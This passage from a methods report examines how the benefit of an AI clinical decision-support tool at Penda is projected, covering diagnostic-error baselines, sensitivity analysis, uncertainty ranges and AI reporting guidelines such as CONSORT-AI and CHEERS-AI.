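The first three inputs give 2.6 million missed diagnoses, and the last, the share that cause serious harm, brings the estimate to about 800,000 serious harms. That share is based on 374 harmed patients. If the errors in those five studies led to serious harm more often than is typical, perhaps because reviewers notice a missed diagnosis more easily when it ends badly, the estimate of 800,000 is too high by the same proportion.

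About half of the 795,000 harms come from diseases that Newman-Toker and colleagues did not examine individually. The largest single entry is "other infections", with 107,000 harms. They assigned it the average error rate of five named infections, including sepsis and pneumonia.

The reported plausible range is 598,000 to 1,023,000. Counting only the main diagnosis for each hospital stay, instead of the first two, lowered the total to 549,000, which is below that range. The range covers uncertainty about the rates but not about which diagnoses to count.

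Other researchers' totals vary even more. Newman-Toker and colleagues cite earlier estimates ranging from 12 million to more than 100 million diagnostic errors a year, and from 40,000 to 4 million serious harms. Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023), in an editorial published with the study, recall that one early estimate, 40,000 to 80,000 hospital deaths a year, was "back-of-the-napkin".

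Emergency doctors have strongly criticised a related 2022 federal review, which Newman-Toker also led. It reported that almost one in 18 emergency patients were misdiagnosed, matching the 5.7% rate quoted earlier, and that 250,000 died as a result each year. ACEP Now's *An incorrect report on emergency department diagnostic errors* (2023) objects that the error rate came from three small studies with 1,758 patients in total. All the major American emergency medicine societies signed a response to the review.

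This criticism only partly applies to the 795,000 estimate. Newman-Toker and colleagues took the error rates for five diseases from the 2022 review, but those rates came from separate studies of each disease. The review's overall emergency rate matters more for their cross-check, which added up harms by type of care and got 855,000. If that rate is wrong, the cross-check supports the 795,000 less than it seems to.

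Multiplying a national total by a tool's relative reduction gives a projection that is doubtful at almost every step. Applying the 16% reduction in diagnostic errors at Penda to the national total of 795,000 would give 127,000 Americans saved from death or disability each year, or about one for every 7,800 of the country's more than one billion annual health care visits. Penda's raters found errors in about a third of visits, most of them presumably minor, whereas the national total covers only dangerous diseases, many of which take patients to a hospital rather than a clinic. The calculation also assumes that every clinician uses the tool and that every harm is preventable. Newman-Toker and colleagues describe the preventable share as uncertain, although they suggest that halving the errors for 15 diseases could prevent about 200,000 harms.

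The total also leaves out harm from false positive diagnoses and unnecessary tests. A tool that prompts clinicians to test more patients could therefore lower the national total while adding harm that it doesn't include. Newman-Toker and colleagues warn that replacing missed diagnoses with false alarms is not an improvement.

### Adoption, effect and harm

These cases are few, all American, and mostly about older software, so they can't be used to estimate how often projections of this kind fail, but they do suggest which steps in the projections are weakest.

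Hospitals adopted computerised prescribing slowly. HealthExec's *Leapfrog*, a news report on the Leapfrog Group's hospital survey, gives the share of responding hospitals that had it as 2% in 2001, 33% in 2010 and 96% in the latest survey. As a forecast for the next few years, the group's figure of 522,000 errors averted per year would have been at least a decade too early, and widespread adoption took a large public subsidy.

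The software's weaker effect outside the first sites was a more lasting problem, because buying the software did not fix it. Even when nearly every hospital had the software, the same drug database caught 94% of dangerous orders in one setting and 66% in the other. A projection based on results from a well-run early site should allow for a loss of this kind, which will be larger for difficult checks than for easy ones.

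The step from errors to harm is the one for which researchers had the least evidence. Leapfrog declined to estimate it, and Radley and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether fewer errors meant less harm. The available figures for drug injuries in hospital contradict each other:

- Hillestad and colleagues estimated that computerised prescribing in all hospitals would prevent 200,000 injuries a year. With about 36 million hospital stays a year, that is 0.6 per 100 stays.
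- Radley and colleagues cite a finding that 0.9% of medication errors cause an injury. Applied to the 67 million errors their inputs imply at full use, this gives 600,000 injuries, or 1.7 per 100 stays.
- Classen and colleagues cite a study in which hospitals had 4 fewer preventable injuries per 100 admissions for every 5% increase in their test score. If that means 5 points, the rise in average scores from 2009 to 2018 would have prevented about 9 per 100.

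The last figure is about 17 times the first, even though it covers only a partial improvement to the software and the first covers installing it everywhere. This is most likely because hospitals with high scores are also more careful in other ways, so the software's estimated effect includes the effect of better nurses and pharmacists. The other two figures are also estimates, made by multiplying an error count by an assumed or borrowed rate of harm. Neither research team followed patients to see whether injuries fell.

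## Combining the uncertainties and stating the projection

The number of errors averted per year at Penda depends on the number of eligible visits, the baseline error rate, the relative reduction and how well the effect lasts after the study. All four are uncertain, but most of the ranges given so far account only for uncertainty in the relative reduction.

The last input, the uptake factor, is the share of the effect measured during the seven coached weeks that would remain over an ordinary year at Penda. It differs from the share of advice that clinicians follow, which the relative reduction already reflects. Nobody has measured the uptake factor, so the range of 0.5 to 1 used here is an assumption. Korom and colleagues expect further gains from longer coaching, which would raise the factor above 1, but they have no data beyond the seven weeks.

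The lower end is harder to choose. During the induction month, the relative reduction in diagnostic errors was 40% of the main-period figure, but software faults explain part of that gap, so a lower end of one half seems reasonable. As a rough comparison, clinicians used the earlier, button-operated version of the tool in about 60% of visits.

### Changing one input at a time

A sensitivity analysis measures how much a result changes when its inputs change. In the simplest kind, the analyst varies one input across its plausible range and holds the others at their central values. *Cost-effectiveness of total knee arthroplasty, unicompartmental knee arthroplasty, and high tibial osteotomy*, a Canadian study, does this for each input and plots the results as a tornado diagram, a bar chart that shows which inputs change the result most.

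The central estimate for diagnostic errors is 238,000 visits × 34.5% × 16% × 0.75, or about 9,900 fewer visits with an error each year. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Input | Range | Visits with an error averted per year |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction | 6.9% to 24.2% | 4,200 to 14,900 |
| Uptake factor | 0.5 to 1 | 6,600 to 13,100 |
| Eligible visits | 238,000 to 298,000 | 9,900 to 12,300 |
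| Baseline error rate | 32.1% to 36.9% | 9,200 to 10,500 |

The upper figure for visits applies if Penda's annual total is closer to 500,000 than 400,000. The baseline range accounts only for chance variation in a sample of about 1,500 visits.

The table is only as reliable as the ranges in it. *Cost-utility and budget impact analysis of herpes zoster vaccines in Thai patients* uses ranges from published confidence intervals where possible and otherwise uses values such as 20% either side of the central figure. A 20% range for the uptake factor would run from 0.6 to 0.9 and narrow its row to 7,900 to 11,800, which would make the input we know least about look less important than it is.

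### Changing every input at once

No single row gives the overall range, because several inputs can be wrong at once. A crude way to estimate it is to multiply all the lowest values together, then all the highest. For the relative reduction and the uptake factor, this gives 2,800 to 19,900.

That range is too wide to put beside a 95% confidence interval, because each end requires both inputs to be near their extremes at once. If the data are a fair guide, there is about a 2.5% chance that the true relative reduction is below 6.9%, and reaching the low end would also require an uptake factor close to 0.5. Combining extremes overstates the uncertainty more with each added input. Suppose a projection multiplies five independent inputs, each with a 95% range of 20% either way. The five lowest values give a third of the central estimate and the five highest give two and a half times as much, but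 the 95% range of the product is only about 0.55 to 1.45 times the central estimate. The chance that all five inputs fall below their ranges is about one in 100 million.

Simulation avoids the problem by drawing every input at random, many times. For AI Consult, each round would go like this:

1. Draw a relative reduction from a bell curve centred on 16%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points.
2. Draw an uptake factor, with every value between 0.5 and 1 equally likely.
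3. Multiply both by the 82,100 eligible visits that would contain a diagnostic error without the tool, and record the answer.

A draw of 12% and 0.8 gives 7,900 averted errors, and a draw of 21% and 0.9 gives 15,500. After thousands of rounds, the analyst sorts the answers and cuts off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The Canadian researchers used 3,000 rounds. The Thai researchers used 1,000 and checked that more made no material difference. Extra rounds make the result steadier but can't correct a badly chosen range.

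### The range by hand

With only two uncertain inputs, a calculator is enough. The method uses the relative spread of each input, meaning its standard deviation divided by its average. When independent inputs are multiplied together, their relative spreads combine like this:

combined spread = √(a² + b² + a²b²)

1. **Relative reduction.** The 95% confidence interval runs from 6.9% to 24.2%. Dividing its width by 3.92 gives a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and 4.4 ÷ 16 is about 0.275.
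2. **Uptake factor.** For a range in which every value is equally likely, the standard deviation is the width divided by √12. That is 0.5 ÷ 3.46, or 0.144, and 0.144 ÷ 0.75 is about 0.19.
3. **Combination.** √(0.275² + 0.19² + 0.275² × 0.19²) is about 0.34.
4. **Range.** The standard deviation of the total is 0.34 × 9,900, or about 3,300 visits. Going 1.96 standard deviations either way gives a range of about 3,300 to 16,400.

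The calculation assumes that the two inputs are independent and treats the 238,000 visits and the 34.5% baseline as exact. It also produces a symmetrical range, although products of uncertain numbers usually have a longer tail on the high side. A simulation with the same assumptions gives about 4,100 to 17,100, so the range calculated by hand is slightly low at both ends. Fewer than one in 1,000 simulated results reaches the published 22,000.

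The same steps for treatment errors give about 12,900 visits a year, with a range of 5,200 to 20,500.

### What the range leaves out

Some omissions have only small effects. The baseline and the relative reduction come from the same group of visits, so an unlucky sample could inflate both. Calculating the effect from the two error rates instead raises its relative spread from 0.275 to 0.30 and widens the range to about 2,900 to 16,800. Clustering by clinician matters little for diagnosis. Using the adjusted reduction of 16.8% and its interval gives a range of 3,300 to 17,400.

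Rater bias could matter much more, and a wider bell curve is a poor way to represent it. Elvidge, Hawksworth and colleagues (2024), in *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards for Interventions That Use Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish uncertainty about the value of an input from structural uncertainty, which concerns how the calculation itself is built. Whether physicians reading notes can see real improvements is a structural question, so it is clearer to run separate scenarios:

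- In Kano, where Abaluck and colleagues used physicians who had examined the patients, the relative reduction in plans with any error was about 1.4%. The same reduction in diagnostic errors at Penda would avert them in only about 1,200 visits a year.
- If Penda's raters made many mistakes but made them equally often in both groups, they would have understated the effect. Their agreement on diagnosis is compatible with a true reduction of up to about 12 percentage points. With an uptake factor of 0.75, that would be almost 22,000 visits a year, which matches the published figure by coincidence.

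Both scenarios fall outside the range of 3,300 to 16,400. That range covers sampling error and uncertainty about uptake, and should be labeled that way.

The total subtracts errors caused by the tool only if raters noticed them, and it does not subtract any harm from longer visits. It also does not show how many visits became safer and how many became riskier. In the 2024 safety review of the earlier version, Agweyu and colleagues found that the advice removed a risk in 8.0% of visits, while clinicians adopted potentially harmful advice in 4.6%. At those rates, a year of eligible visits would include about 19,100 made safer and 10,900 made riskier. A projection could report both numbers, though the current version may do better and the review covered only visits in which clinicians had asked for advice.

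### What to measure next

The relative reduction contributes about two thirds of the combined variance (the square of the spread), and the uptake factor the other third. If the uptake factor were known exactly, the projection would still range from roughly 4,200 to 14,900, as the first row of the table shows, compared with 6,600 to 13,100 if the relative reduction were known exactly. The relative reduction is therefore the better of the two to measure next.

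Paying physicians to rate more of the 2025 notes would reduce the uncertainty only a little, because those notes come from the same 106 clinicians. A new study would need more clinicians. It would also be better without a special campaign, because an effect measured in ordinary use already includes uptake, so the projection would not need an assumed factor for it.

Some of that evidence exists from the 2026 trial, which added no incentives to use the tool and had a panel rate the notes from 2,000 visits. Agweyu and colleagues report the result as an odds ratio for a better rating, which can't be converted into an NNT without the share of visits at each score. They plan to release the raw scores within a year of the paper's publication in June 2026. Anyone could then choose a cut-off score for an error, count the errors in each group and calculate an NNT for ordinary use.

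With about 1,000 visits in each group and error rates like those of 2025, the margin of error would still be about 4 percentage points either way, before accounting for clustering. For a reduction of 5.5 points, that is a relative spread of 0.38, slightly larger than the 0.34 above, but based on data instead of a guess about uptake.

### What a single figure is good for

A budget needs one number per line, and the average of the range is the right one to use. Sometimes the range makes no difference to the decision. Running the model for all eligible visits would cost about $9,500 a year. Per visit with an averted diagnostic error, that is 96 cents at the central estimate, $2.90 at the low end of the range and 58 cents at the high end. A manager who thinks $3 is a good price would make the same decision anywhere in that range.

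If visits took 3.4 minutes longer, as in 2025, each averted error would take 50 minutes of clinicians' time at the high end of the projection and more than four hours at the low end. These two figures could lead to different decisions, so the manager needs the range for staff time.

A single figure also helps to compare options, because uncertainties that the options share partly cancel. Two tools for the same clinics have the same visits and baseline, so the comparison depends only on their effects and uptake. Penda could also use the model to estimate the benefit of its coaching. If coaching raises the uptake factor from 0.5 to 1, it averts errors in about 6,600 more visits a year, which Penda can weigh against the time its peer champions and managers spend on it.

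The case for publishing a total is that readers will calculate one anyway, by dividing the 400,000 visits by the NNT of 18.1. Researchers know their inputs better than readers do and can show them. Korom and colleagues published the annual visits, the NNT and the number of visits they excluded, so a reader can find the mismatch between these figures and correct it.

People may quote the total without its conditions. In the body of their paper, Korom and colleagues begin the projection with "If Penda adopted AI Consult across its 400,000 annual visits". The abstract omits the "if" and the 400,000, and people quote the abstract. RAND's $81 billion figure was also repeated without its conditions, even though it was labeled "potential". Publishing a total is reasonable if the same sentence gives the range and the main condition.

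### What the reporting guidelines require

None of the main guidelines was written for annual projections, but together they cover almost every input. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items that every report of a randomised trial should include. For a yes-or-no outcome, these include the result in each group and both the absolute and relative effects, with a measure of precision. The 2010 version only recommended giving both effects. A new item covers how the treatment was actually delivered, including adherence, which for decision support means uptake.

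Software also poses a problem because its version can change between or during studies. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, introduced CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the general checklist. Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should state which version of the algorithm they used, whether earlier studies tested the same one, and whether it changed during the trial. They should also explain how the algorithm's output was used in decisions and report any analysis of its errors.

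Even careful teams find it difficult to report exactly which model they tested. Agweyu and colleagues give the model in their trial as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but they enrolled their first patients on 22 April, so either the model changed in the early weeks or the label is imprecise. Their team included Xiaoxuan Liu and Alastair Denniston, who helped write CONSORT-AI, the reporting guideline for trials of AI. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* reviewed 65 such trials and found that the typical report met 90% of the guideline's requirements, but that researchers often left out the algorithm version.

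Many decision-support tools are first tested in live care before anyone runs a large trial, and DECIDE-AI is the guideline for that stage. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* describes its focus as safety and human factors. The DECIDE-AI checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, requires researchers to describe the system's intended effect on patient outcomes. An error count alone would not meet that requirement. The 2025 AI Consult study followed a different guideline, SQUIRE 2.0, because Penda ran it as a quality improvement project.

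CHEERS-AI, which Elvidge and colleagues wrote for cost-effectiveness studies, is the guideline closest to the projection. Under its 38 items, researchers should report every input with its range, show how uncertainty about the inputs affects the result, and explain why any assumption about the tool's benefit is plausible. An uptake factor of 0.5 to 1 would be one such assumption. Researchers should also state whether they measured health, diagnosis or the process of care.

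Few researchers seem to follow the CHEERS-AI checklist yet. When Elvidge and colleagues applied it to nine published evaluations, they found five items that none of the evaluations reported adequately. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* found no mention of CHEERS-AI in 18 evaluations of AI eye screening, although most were published before the checklist.

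### What a projection should state

Here is the minimum, with the values for diagnostic errors at Penda:

- **Error definition:** a score of 1 or 2 out of 5 from a physician reading the notes.
- **Baseline error rate:** 34.5% of visits.
- **Effect, in both forms:** a reduction of 5.5 percentage points (2.3 to 8.8), or 16.0% in relative terms (6.9% to 24.2%).
- **Visits counted:** 238,000 eligible visits out of 400,000.
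- **Uptake:** measured while managers coached clinicians, with half to all of the effect assumed to last.
- **Period:** seven weeks in March and April 2025, scaled up to a year.
- **Model version:** GPT-4o, with Penda's own instructions and alert thresholds.
- **Patient outcomes:** treatment failure in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08).

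### Questions to ask of someone else's projection

- **Do the visits match those in the study?** Be suspicious if the total uses every visit an organisation records, including those without a consultation.
- **Do the baseline and the effect belong together?** The warning sign is a national error rate from one source multiplied by a relative reduction from another, with different definitions of an error.
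- **Has someone misread an odds ratio?** Check whether the claimed percentage reduction is exactly 1 minus an odds ratio.
- **Has the NNT travelled unchanged?** A projection that uses one NNT for clinics with very different error rates has assumed the same absolute reduction everywhere.
- **Does it count one lapse several times?** Look for a grand total that adds up errors in history, tests, diagnosis and treatment.
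- **Which results are missing?** If the effect comes from the best weeks or the best sites, the paper may report weaker results that never reached the calculation.
- **Has an error become a harm?** The giveaway is a sentence about patients saved when the researchers only rated notes.

The abstract of the 2025 study says that AI Consult "would avert diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits" a year at Penda. The evidence supports this version:

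> AI Consult would reduce the number of eligible Penda visits with a diagnostic error, as judged by physicians reading the notes, by about 9,900 a year, from about 82,000. The range is 3,300 to 16,400, assuming that half to all of the effect measured during seven weeks of coaching lasts. A later randomised trial found no significant difference in patient outcomes.
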